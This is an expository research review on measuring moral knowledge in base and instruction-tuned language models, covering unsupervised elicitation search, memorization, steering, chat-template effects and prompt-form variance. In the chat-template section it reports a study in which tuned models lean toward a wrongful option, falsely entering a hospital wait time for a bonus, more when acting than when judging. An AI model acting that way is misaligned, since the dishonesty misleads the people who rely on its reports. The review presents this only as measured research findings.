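With the published settings, T starts at 10 and falls to about 1.2 after 2,000 rounds. Over those rounds, the probability that the search accepts a change that lowers the score by 5 drops from 61% to about 1.4%, so it can explore early on and becomes stricter later. It can also correct early mistakes, because it can return to items that already have labels.

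Repairing contradictions helps prevent a useless solution in which every item is labeled "True", making each label easy to predict from the others. When Wen and colleagues removed the consistency rules, the search almost always ended this way on one task but rarely on another.

### Results on moral judgments

Alizadeh and colleagues applied the search to four base models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and OLMo2-13B. They used a random sample of 2,024 judgments from the Norm Bank and four parts of ETHICS, leaving out virtue ethics. They give the ETHICS sample size as 2,024 in the text, but their table lists 1,024 items for each part, or 4,096 in total.

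With zero-shot prompts, Llama-3.1-8B was only slightly above chance on the Norm Bank, and Llama-3.1-70B reached about 75%. After the search, every model agreed with the human labels at least 81% of the time. The 8B model's poor zero-shot score and large gain resemble the pattern Hu and Frank describe, in which task demands hurt small models most.

The next table shows how accuracy on ETHICS changed, in percent.

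| Part of ETHICS | Base model | Zero-shot | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | Llama-3.1-8B | 65 | 86 |
| Commonsense morality | Mistral-7B | 67 | 96 |
| Deontology and justice | Llama-3.1-8B | about 58 | 80 |
| Deontology and justice | Llama-3.1-70B | below 80 | 94 |
| Utilitarianism | Llama-3.1-8B | 52 | 60 |
| Utilitarianism | Llama-3.1-70B | 76 | 82 |
| Utilitarianism | Mistral-7B | 49 | 60 |

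The gains on utilitarianism were small but probably real, since the standard error of a 50% score on 1,024 questions is 1.6 points. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the low scores to the difficulty of weighing consequences for different people, but this part of ETHICS only requires choosing the more pleasant of two experiences. Their sample prompt also asks first which statement is "more useful" and then which is more pleasant, which could lower a base model's score. GPT-3 did better than Mistral-7B when GPT-3 rated each experience separately, although it is also a much larger model. The format may therefore explain part of the low scores.

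The researchers also fine-tuned the models on the labels the search had found, which improved accuracy slightly. On the Norm Bank, three of the four models did slightly better after training on these labels than after training on human ones. The researchers conclude that pretrained models have considerable moral reasoning abilities that elicitation can bring out.

### The missing few-shot baseline

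Alizadeh and colleagues describe comparisons with zero-shot prompts for the base and chat models, prompts with many solved examples for the chat models, and fine-tuning on human labels. Their discussion mentions many-shot prompting of base models, but their list of baselines doesn't include it, and they describe no calibration. The difference between the zero-shot scores and the search therefore includes every effect of replacing a bare question with a long prompt full of examples.

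A badly placed threshold could explain part of the search's gain on commonsense morality. Calibration alone gave base Llama-3.1-8B a larger gain on reading comprehension.

Another part could come simply from seeing examples. Shrivastava and colleagues gave base models a few solved examples with randomly assigned labels. On the tasks from the original Internal Coherence Maximization study, these prompts recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between zero-shot accuracy and accuracy with many correctly labeled examples. When a model ranked answers by helpfulness and harmlessness, a single randomly labeled example brought its accuracy within one percentage point of its accuracy with correctly labeled examples. On math solutions, accuracy was about 61% with random labels and about 68% with correct ones.

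Random labels don't always help. When the task was to tell which of two blog posts a man had written, accuracy was significantly lower with random labels than with a zero-shot prompt.

The researchers then tried a simpler alternative to the search. They used the model's own zero-shot predictions as labels in a new prompt, repeated the process, and removed contradictions between rounds. This closed 83% to 100% of the gap. None of these tests used moral data, but a similar result on the Norm Bank would mean that the search had contributed little.

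Such a result would strengthen the case that base models acquire moral knowledge in pretraining, because random labels contain no moral information. It would weaken the conclusion that base models are poor moral judges without an advanced algorithm or later training, since their low zero-shot scores would mostly reflect an unsuitable prompt.

Shrivastava and colleagues found another fault that lowers zero-shot scores. The prompts in the published code for the search ended with a space. Llama models normally treat the space before a word as part of that word's token, so after a separate space they predict a number instead of a word. Removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy slightly and improved accuracy with randomly labeled examples more. If Alizadeh and colleagues reused that format, their base-model scores are probably a little too low.

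The search has also been hard to reproduce. On one task, Shrivastava and colleagues found that its accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before it had labeled 256 items, although the original researchers confirmed the settings were correct. A researcher without human labels wouldn't know when to stop the search. Independent runs on the moral data would show whether the gains there are more stable.

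### Memorized test items

ETHICS and the Norm Bank were public for years before developers trained these four models, so the training data may have included test items with their labels. The longer ETHICS scenarios also come from public Reddit threads, where the verdict appears alongside the story. A model that has memorized an answer can seem to have general moral knowledge.

Wen and colleagues discuss this problem for their own tests, pointing out that Llama's zero-shot scores were close to chance, which they consider evidence against memorization. But the search helps only if a model has learned something that a zero-shot prompt fails to bring out, and that could include memorized labels. They also note that they changed the format of two test sets, which makes copying harder but doesn't rule it out. Their best evidence is a successful test on private data that was not in the model's pretraining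 data, and the moral study has no such test.

Alizadeh and colleagues report no check for memorization. One would be especially useful because Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter base model, scored 96% on commonsense morality, while GPT-4.1, a far more capable instruction-tuned model, scored about 95% on short ETHICS scenarios in *ProMoral-Bench*. The two studies used different samples and prompts, so Mistral could match GPT-4.1 without having memorized the labels, but memorization would produce the same result. A researcher could distinguish the two explanations by running the search on newly written scenarios, or on old ones with a detail changed to reverse the verdict.

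### Which label means "true"

A search without human labels could in principle get every answer backwards. Wen and colleagues give an example with four claims. Two are that lying is more harmless than honesty and that honesty is more harmless than lying, and the other two compare cheating on software tests with writing correct code in the same way.

Opposite claims must have opposite labels, so there are four ways to label the set. Two are coherent. One of these favors honesty and correct code, and the other reverses every label, so it favors lying and cheating. The remaining two are incoherent (one favors both honesty and cheating, for example), and the labels within each are hard to predict from one another.

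If the labels were meaningless symbols, such as X and Y, the two coherent labelings could be equally predictable. The words "True" and "False" make one labeling more predictable, because the model learned their meanings in pretraining and assigns a higher probability to "True" as the label for the claim about honesty. If the search had chosen the labeling with every label reversed for Llama-3.1-8B, the model's accuracy on commonsense morality would have been 14% instead of 86%.

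The eight random starting labels could still push the search in the wrong direction. To test this, Wen and colleagues made all the starting labels wrong on a set of questions about common misconceptions. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell only moderately. The high scores on moral questions suggest that the search found the right direction there too. They also confirm that the search's success depends on the model's understanding of words such as "wrong" and "reasonable", which is part of the moral knowledge under test.

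### What the unlabeled items add

Unlabeled items can help a model infer what the question is about, even though they don't include the annotators' judgments. The justice part of ETHICS groups related statements about what someone deserves. A model shown several reasons for the same demand may infer from the contrast, which the dataset's creators supplied, that the quality of the reason matters.

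*Large (Vision) Language Models Are Unsupervised In-Context Learners* uses the same idea, making joint predictions for many inputs instead of independent ones, without labeled examples. The accuracy of such a method measures how well a model judges many items together, and the model may do worse on a single scenario.

Another experiment gives a rough idea of how well the labels transfer to new items. Alizadeh and colleagues used the search to label 4,000 Norm Bank items and trained a Mistral-based model on them. That model labeled the rest of the roughly 199,000 training items, and the researchers trained a final model on the resulting labels. The final model agreed with people on 71.3% to 75.4% of new items, compared with at least 81% for labels taken directly from the search. The drop may be due as much to the extra training steps as to the missing context.

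Considering items together can also improve results for reasons that have little to do with moral knowledge. Alizadeh and colleagues combined 38 statements about human rights with 213 social groups, which gave 8,094 claims such as "women have the right to equal pay". Base models made errors on 11.97% of them with zero-shot prompts and chat models on 9.85%, while the search reduced the error rate to 4.1%. But claims about the same right differ only in the group they name, so when their labels are identical, each is easy to predict from the others. The search therefore favors treating groups alike, whether or not the model does so when it judges each claim separately.

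The search can also find an unintended rule. Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked for the better poem in each pair. Accuracy was no better than chance, because nothing connected the sun with the model's idea of a good poem. A search succeeds only if the intended distinction is salient to the model.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested what happens when another distinction is more salient. They replaced the full search with a method that takes less compute, feeding predictions back into the prompt, and also tried several methods that read a model's internal state. When the task was to label political statements as factually correct or incorrect, nearly all of these methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than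 their accuracy.

A search for a moral distinction could instead find the distinction between pleasant and unpleasant events. Most condemned actions in a test like ETHICS are also unpleasant to read about, so labels based on unpleasantness could agree with the annotators fairly often. Cases where the two distinctions give different labels, such as a painful but necessary operation or a cheerful fraud, would test whether the search had found the moral one.

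Confidence also does not show that a question has an agreed answer. In another experiment, Canavan and colleagues mixed math solutions with political claims about what ought to be done. Some methods ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones more than 80% of the time, but all of them produced about as much confidence on the political claims as on the math. A researcher using such a method could therefore get confident verdicts on moral questions that people disagree about.

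### Moral categories in a model's internal state

A researcher can bypass the answer format by examining a model's internal state, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing a text. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) did this for seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions, using Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

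For each of these foundations, the researchers ran about 200 short scenarios through a model and averaged its internal states. They subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios to get a direction in the space of those states. They then measured how far Reddit posts that people had already labeled by foundation lay along that direction.

All five directions separated relevant posts from comparison texts in all seven base models, but only slightly. A relevant post lay further along the direction than a comparison text a median of 61% of the time for authority, the easiest category, and 56% for loyalty, the hardest, compared with 50% by chance. These figures are somewhat higher than they would be with a layer chosen in advance, because the researchers picked the layer with the best separation for each model and category.

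The directions were unstable in some base models. In Llama-3.1-8B, they pointed the wrong way in 33% of layers, compared with 4% after instruction tuning. Tuning strengthened some categories in some models and weakened all five in Qwen2.5-7B. Yu and colleagues conclude that later training modifies moral structure that pretraining has already created.

This is evidence that base models represent what kind of moral concern a text raises, but not that they represent the correct verdict. A model could recognize that a post is about loyalty without having any information about whether people would condemn the person in it.

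### Why readable information may not affect answers

Even a clear signal in the internal state may have no influence on what the model writes. In a simplified model, the preference for "wrong" over "fine" is

log P("wrong") − log P("fine") = w · h + c

Here h is the internal state, w describes how the rest of the model responds to it, and c is a constant. Suppose a moral category shifts h by d along a direction v. A researcher who knows v can read the category from h. The preference changes by d × (w · v), which is zero if w and v are perpendicular, however large d is.

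Researchers test for influence by adding v to the internal state and seeing whether the answers change, which is called steering. Yu and colleagues did this while models rated items from 1 to 5 on a questionnaire about the five foundations. The slopes below show how strongly the ratings responded, relative to the usual size of the internal state.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
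|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.13 | 2.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 1.42 |

A push equal to 10% of the usual size would change base Mistral's ratings by only about 0.01 points and the tuned version's by about 0.26. In the Qwen models, by contrast, the effects were two to four times as large in the base versions as in the tuned ones. The moral information that a researcher can read from a base model therefore influences answers much more in some models than in others.

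Steering results can also be ambiguous. A base model may respond weakly because it handles the questionnaire badly, so the answer format can affect this method too. A strong response shows that steering along a direction can change the answers, but the model may not rely on that direction without steering.

Reading a model's internal states also doesn't always reveal more than prompting it. Wen and colleagues compared their search method, Internal Coherence Maximization, with contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction in the model's internal states that gives opposite answers to a claim and its negation. On questions about common misconceptions, contrast-consistent search reached 63.0% accuracy and Internal Coherence Maximization reached 90.9%.

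### Raw text and chat templates

Format also complicates any comparison between base and instruction-tuned models. Developers train instruction-tuned models with a chat template, a fixed set of markers that separates the user's messages from the model's replies. Base models normally have no such template. A researcher can give both models raw text, which is unusual input for the instruction-tuned model, or give each its usual format, in which case both the model and the format differ.

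*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) shows how much the method can matter. In one scenario, a hospital employee named Dana can report the true average emergency-room wait of 38 minutes or falsely enter 29, which would earn a bonus. The model chooses an action as Dana and separately judges what Dana should do. The gap is the probability it gives the wrongful option when acting minus the probability it gives that option when judging. The table shows the average gap on matching control scenarios, which remove the incentive to cheat.

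| Model | Format | Gap without the incentive |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B base | Raw text | 0.024 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | Raw text | −0.038 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | Chat template | 0.055 |

The apparent effect of tuning reverses with the format. With raw text alone, tuning appears to have made the model more cautious when it acts than when it judges, but with the chat template, the same tuned model leans toward the wrongful option when it acts.

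The three averages cover different subsets of the scenarios, but a better-matched comparison gives the same result. At an earlier stage of OLMo-3's tuning, the gap was −0.019 with raw text and 0.033 with the template on the same 310 scenarios.

No standard correction would fix this distortion, because it depends on how developers tuned the model. Tulu 3 and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were instruction-tuned from the same base model, but raw text lowered the gap by 0.015 for the final version of Tulu 3 and had no detectable effect on Meta's model.

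Reblitz-Richardson therefore treats the base-model figures as descriptive and relies on comparisons between tuning stages that use the same template. On 586 control scenarios, OLMo-3's gap was 0.021 after training on sample answers, 0.033 after training on preferences, and 0.039 in the final model. These comparisons isolate the effects of later training but don't measure how the base model would behave with the same template.

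The study measures a difference between acting and judging, not agreement with human moral labels. But it measures both acting and judging by the probabilities of option letters, which many tests of moral knowledge also use. Alizadeh and colleagues found that the chat versions of the two Llama models scored about 8 percentage points higher than the base versions on the Norm Bank with zero-shot prompts. A difference of that size could come from moral training, familiarity with questions, or a layout that suits one model better.

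## Which procedures give stable estimates

Before comparing models, a researcher needs to know how much a score would change under a slightly different measurement procedure. An 8-point difference between a base model and its chat version means little if a new prompt form could change either score by 8 points.

### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives about the same result, both with the same prompt and with other prompt forms that ask the same question. It is valid if it measures moral judgment and not something else, such as a preference for the word "No". A reliable measurement can still be invalid. For example, a model that always answers "No" to "Was that wrong?" scores 50% on a balanced test every time.

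Log-probability scoring always produces the same score for the same prompt. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), which introduces higher-level mathematics questions, lists this repeatability as an advantage of scoring, along with not having to extract an answer from generated text. But repeatability doesn't show whether a score would hold under other prompt forms or whether it is valid. In Histoires Morales, scoring actions by likelihood gave near-chance results in every version of the test. The likelihoods were fairly reliable, but they measured what people write about rather than what they condemn.

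Some ways of making a score more stable also make it less valid. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), which introduces the Ling 2.0 models, attributes unstable scores during pretraining to random changes in the model between checkpoints (versions saved during training) and to noise in the measurement itself. To reduce the measurement noise, the developers use Pass@k, which gives credit if at least one of k sampled answers is correct. This can work for programming problems, where a correct answer is hard to guess. But on a moral test with two possible answers, a model guessing at random would pass about 97% of the questions with k = 5 (1 − 0.5⁵).

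Moral verdicts can also be fairly consistent when a prompt is repeated but shift when it is changed, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva found in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026). They gave four instruction-tuned models 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. When a model received the same prompt again, its verdicts disagreed 4% to 13% of the time. Trivial edits to the story changed 7.5% of verdicts, and retelling it from another point of view changed 24.3%.

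Changing the instructions had the largest effect. The researchers used 1,200 original and edited stories and varied where the instructions appeared and whether the explanation came before the verdict. Prompts that required one of the fixed verdicts agreed only 67.6% of the time. When the researchers included a prompt with no instructions, which the models answered with free-form advice, all three versions agreed in 35.7% of cases.

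These figures somewhat overstate the contrast between repetition and rewording. The temperature was 0.4, which makes repeated answers more uniform. The smaller sample also had equal numbers of each of four verdicts, including "no one at fault", the verdict that changed most easily. Part of the disagreement over free-form advice may come from how the advice was classified, since two human annotators agreed on only 66.1% of the replies they checked.

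### Sampling error and prompt-form error

Suppose each prompt form gives its own probability of condemnation, and a researcher wants the average p over all reasonable forms. The researcher picks F forms at random, draws n samples from each and averages the results. The variance of that average is approximately

τ²/F + p(1 − p)/(Fn)

where τ is the standard deviation of the probability across forms. The first term is the error from having picked these forms and not others. The second is the sampling error derived earlier, which the formula slightly overstates because p(1 − p) already includes some of the variation between forms. The table uses τ = 0.15 and p = 0.7.

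| Design | Variance from forms | Variance from sampling | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 form, 1,000 samples | 0.02250 | 0.00021 | 0.15 |
| 10 forms, 10 samples each | 0.00225 | 0.00210 | 0.07 |
| 100 forms, 1 sample each | 0.00023 | 0.00210 | 0.05 |
| 10 forms, scored exactly | 0.00225 | 0 | 0.05 |

A hundred samples spread over ten forms give a better estimate than a thousand samples from one form. Sampling error depends only on the total number of samples, so a researcher with a fixed number of samples should spread them over as many forms as possible. Scoring removes sampling error but not the error from the choice of prompt form. One scored form has a standard error of 0.15, the same as one form sampled a thousand times.

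Sampling error matters less for the average over a whole test. With one sample for each of 687 scenarios, the error in the average is about √(0.21/687), or 0.02. Scoring therefore helps most with estimating a model's judgment of a single scenario. Unlike sampling error, label bias can push every scenario in the same direction, and adding scenarios doesn't reduce that shift.

The formula also assumes that the forms are a random selection, but in practice researchers write a handful by hand. If all ten forms use the word "wrong", their average still contains any bias toward that word, and adding ten more forms that use it would not remove the bias.

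### The MoralChoice procedure

Scherrer and colleagues designed the MoralChoice survey to average over prompt forms. One of its clear scenarios describes a driver approaching a pedestrian who is crossing the street. The driver can slow down and wait, or accelerate and hit the pedestrian. The survey asks about each scenario in three ways:

- The A/B form labels the actions A and B, asks which the model would do, and requires a letter.
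- The Repeat form lists the actions without letters and asks the model to copy out its choice.
- The Compare form asks whether the model prefers one action over the other and requires "yes" or "no".

Each form appears with the actions in both orders, which makes six prompts per scenario. At five samples per prompt for clear scenarios and ten for ambiguous ones, the survey collects 30 or 60 answers per scenario. The main result is the marginal action likelihood, which is the average probability of an action a over the six prompts z:

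P̄(a) = (1/6) Σ_z P(a | z)

Scherrer and colleagues weight the prompts equally but note that other weights could lead to different conclusions. If the six prompts were chosen at random and had the spread assumed above, the standard error for one scenario would be about 0.10 with five samples per prompt, 0.09 with ten, and 0.06 with exact scores.

An average near 0.5 can mean that a model is undecided or that its answer depends on the prompt. Two further measures separate these cases. The question-form-specific action entropy, or QF-E, is the model's average uncertainty within a single prompt. For two actions it runs from 0, when the model always gives the same answer, to 1, when its answers split evenly. Question-form consistency, or QF-C, measures how similar the six prompts' results are:

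QF-C = 1 − (1/6) Σ_z KL(P_z ‖ P̄)

P_z is the pair of action probabilities under prompt z. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The next table shows both measures for invented models.

| Probability of action 1 in the six prompts | Average | QF-E | QF-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in all six | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in three, 0 in three | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
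| 0.9 in three, 0.1 in three | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 in all six | 0.9 | 0.47 | 1 |

A model that gives an action a probability of 0.5 in all six prompts is undecided, while one that gives it 1 in three prompts and 0 in the other three may just be choosing whichever action comes first. QF-E and QF-C together account for all the uncertainty in the average, since the entropy of P̄ equals QF-E + (1 − QF-C).

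In the survey, most models strongly favored the commonsense action in the clear scenarios, but six of the smallest were unsure on average. Three of these, all early OpenAI models, gave confident answers that changed with the order of the actions and the form of the question. The other three, from Google and BigScience, were consistent across prompts but uncertain in each one. The marginal action likelihood alone would not have distinguished the two groups.

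Small samples distort both measures. Five answers can't split evenly, so a model with a true probability of 0.5 in every prompt looks more decided and less consistent than it is. Its expected QF-E and QF-C are about 0.83 and 0.86, when both should be 1. Scoring likelihoods would avoid this if the answer set is complete.

The survey's rule of entering 0.5 for any prompt without a valid answer would cause more trouble with base models. If a model gives 0.9 in three prompts and never answers the other three, its average falls to 0.7, so a failure to follow the format looks like moral uncertainty. This mattered little in the survey because most models gave invalid answers only around 1% of the time or less, though the rate was higher for some small ones. The survey included no base models, which could fail to answer far more often, so reporting the missing prompts separately would be clearer.

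*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* reuses the six prompts on 22 instruction-tuned models, with ten samples per prompt, or 60 per scenario. Where the matching rules find no answer, a language model classifies the text. The study measures how adding a morally relevant detail to a scenario changes judgments, for example when anonymous hostages become the decision-maker's own family. Most shifts were 5 to 15 percentage points toward breaking a moral rule.

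Sixty samples would not reliably reveal a shift that small in one scenario. The study could detect it because it averaged over 138 to 269 scenarios for each kind of detail and used the same six prompts for both versions of each scenario. Subtracting one version's result from the other's cancels any prompt effect the two share.

### Stable scores for base models

The best evidence on stable measurement of base models comes from tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) analyzed 30 such tests in *Signal and Noise*. They defined noise as the variation in a model's score over its last few checkpoints, and signal as the gap between the best and worst models, each divided by the average score. When a test has a high ratio of signal to noise, the differences between models are large compared with the fluctuations in each model's score.

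The researchers compared each test's usual score with the bits per byte of the correct answer:

−log₂ P(correct answer | question) / (bytes in the answer)

Bits per byte (lower is better) responds to any change in the correct answer's probability, whereas accuracy changes only when the correct answer overtakes another answer.

The table gives the signal-to-noise ratio under both scores. It also shows how often results from small models correctly predicted which of two pretraining datasets would produce the better large model. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

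| Test | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Correct predictions, usual score | Correct predictions, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 5.5 | 48.0 | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| Average of all 30 tests | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77.0% | 83.7% |

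SocialIQA, which asks about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations, is the closest of these tests to moral judgment, and it improved greatly. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is usually scored by checking the answer the model writes out. Small models rarely answer correctly, so likelihood gave much more information than generated answers did. Averaging scores over several checkpoints also raised the share of correct predictions for the 30-test average from 68.9% to 71.3%.

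Bits per byte is a flawed measure for moral tests because it ignores the incorrect answers. Suppose that during training the probability of "wrong" after a description of a theft rises from 0.2 to 0.4, while that of "fine" rises from 0.3 to 0.6. Bits per byte improves, but "fine" is still 1.5 times as likely as "wrong". The model has learned to give a verdict here, but nothing about theft. A researcher could instead divide the probability of the correct verdict by the total probability of both verdicts. This score is also continuous, and in this example it stays at 0.4.

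Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, compared many more choices on 26 base models with 2 billion parameters, using 80 tasks in Norwegian, Finnish, French and Spanish. They preferred procedures whose scores rose steadily during training, stood well clear of guessing, and ranked the models in the same order from one checkpoint to the next. They then compared pairs of procedures that differed in a single choice:

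- The probability of the correct answer beat the alternatives in 93% of comparisons. On three larger models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, this fell to 63%, and accuracy became more useful.
- Prompts with five solved examples beat prompts with none in 70% of comparisons.
- Using a single prompt won only 37% of comparisons with using several. Whether the researchers averaged the prompts' scores or took the best one made little difference.

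Choices like these can determine which model looks best. Two procedures ranked the same six Norwegian models, and their rankings had a Kendall's τ of −0.6. Without ties, this means they put 12 of the 15 pairs of models in opposite orders. Both procedures used five solved examples and several prompts, but they differed in answer format, length correction, metric and how they combined the tasks.

Qian and colleagues warn that a procedure can meet all three criteria and still measure only a narrow ability. On a moral test, a steadily rising score may partly reflect the model's growing familiarity with the answer format, and agreement with human moral judgments may not improve steadily during training.

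### Likelihoods and written answers

In tests of instruction-tuned models, written answers gave more stable estimates than scored likelihoods. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested models with 12 prompt templates that differed in wording and answer format. They ranked four open models on ARC-Challenge under each template. The average correlation between rankings was 0.30 when they scored the answer options by likelihood and 0.92 when another language model judged the written answers. With likelihood scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates.

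Four models is a small number to rank, but human annotators supported the result. They checked Gemma-2's written answers to 50 of the questions. For 86% of these questions, its answers were either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. The advantage depends on recognizing answers correctly, rather than on sampling itself. On a mathematics test where carefully written rules could match equivalent answers, the rules and the judging model both gave correlations of about 0.96.

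The conflict with Heineman and colleagues' results probably comes from differences between the models. A tuned model can produce a written answer under almost any template, but its reply may not naturally begin with the option letter. A small base model often can't produce a usable written answer, though its probabilities may still favor the correct one. For a capable base model with a good few-shot prompt, either method could give more stable estimates than the other.

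The ranking can also depend on the pretraining data. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) reports that base models can swap ranks between likelihood-based and generated-answer tests when their pretraining included many questions with answers. Comparing two base models on generated moral verdicts may therefore measure which one was trained on more questions with answers.

*No Second Run* (2026) found that the best way of testing a base model changed from one checkpoint to another, and took the highest score from several procedures at each checkpoint. Like the OLMES rule of reporting the better of two formats, this biases scores upward through chance, and the bias grows with the number of procedures. With 500 two-answer questions, the best of ten independent runs of random guessing would average about 53.4%, rather than 50%. Averaging over fixed prompts avoids this bias.

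None of these comparisons tested base models on moral judgments, so they don't show which method would rank base models more consistently on a moral test.

### A procedure for testing a base model

The steps below apply to a test with two verdicts. They make an estimate more stable, but a researcher still needs non-moral control questions in the same format to check whether a low score reflects a lack of moral knowledge.

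1. Fix the answer sets, prompt forms and scoring rule before seeing any test results. Texts sampled from a few spare scenarios can show which words the model uses for each verdict. There is direct evidence that the choice of words matters, since different word pairs gave GPT-2 and Qwen2 very different correlations with moral surveys. The case for choosing in advance rests on reasoning, because someone who chooses afterwards can pick the words that give the most pleasing result.

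2. Score both answer sets and report the total probability they capture under each prompt form. This step rests on arithmetic. The total limits how far the scored verdict could differ from the verdicts in sampled text, but a high total doesn't show that the verdicts are correct.

3. Cross the labels and the orders. Ask whether each act was wrong and also whether it was okay, and list any options in both orders. Base models have shown strong label and position biases on non-moral questions, and tuned models have shown them on moral dilemmas. Wasson and colleagues describe presenting both orders as standard practice. For ratings from 1 to 7, *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) inverts the options and averages the results, since a bias can only push a rating up or down. The cancellation is exact only if the bias is equally strong in both versions.

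4. Vary the solved examples, their order and the layout, keeping the labels balanced. The evidence for this step comes directly from base models, though on non-moral tasks. Reordering four examples moved some models from near chance to above 85%, and Qian and colleagues found that several prompts gave better information than one.

5. Sample answers for a subset of scenarios at temperature 1, without truncation. Twenty samples for each of 50 scenarios give 1,000 texts. If half contain a usable verdict and 70% of those condemn the act, the standard error is about 0.02. A gap of more than about 0.04 between the scores and the sampled frequencies is then a reason to look for a missing answer string or a wrong setting. This check rests mainly on the arithmetic that connects the two methods. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Models and E-Models*, provide limited support from eight instruction-tuned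 models that wrote long lists of numbers with prescribed frequencies. The models' average token probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by 0.04 or less per number.

6. Report the result for every prompt form as well as the average and the standard deviation. Direct evidence shows that results vary between forms in both base and tuned models. Using the standard deviation to calculate a margin of error rests on the assumption that the forms represent the ones that other researchers might reasonably use.

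A full design could combine two wordings of the question, two option orders and five sets of solved examples, for 20 prompts per scenario. The two wordings are deliberate opposites, as are the two orders, so the researcher should first average over their four combinations within each set of examples. The spread of these five averages then shows how much the result depends on the examples.

To compare two models, the researcher should give both the same 20 prompts and subtract one model's score from the other's within each set of examples. Suppose one model leads by 0.09, 0.02, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.06 on the five sets. The average lead is 0.06, with a standard error of 0.012 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.09. The lead can be this clear even if each model's score varies by 0.10 or more between sets, as long as the same examples raise or lower both models' scores.
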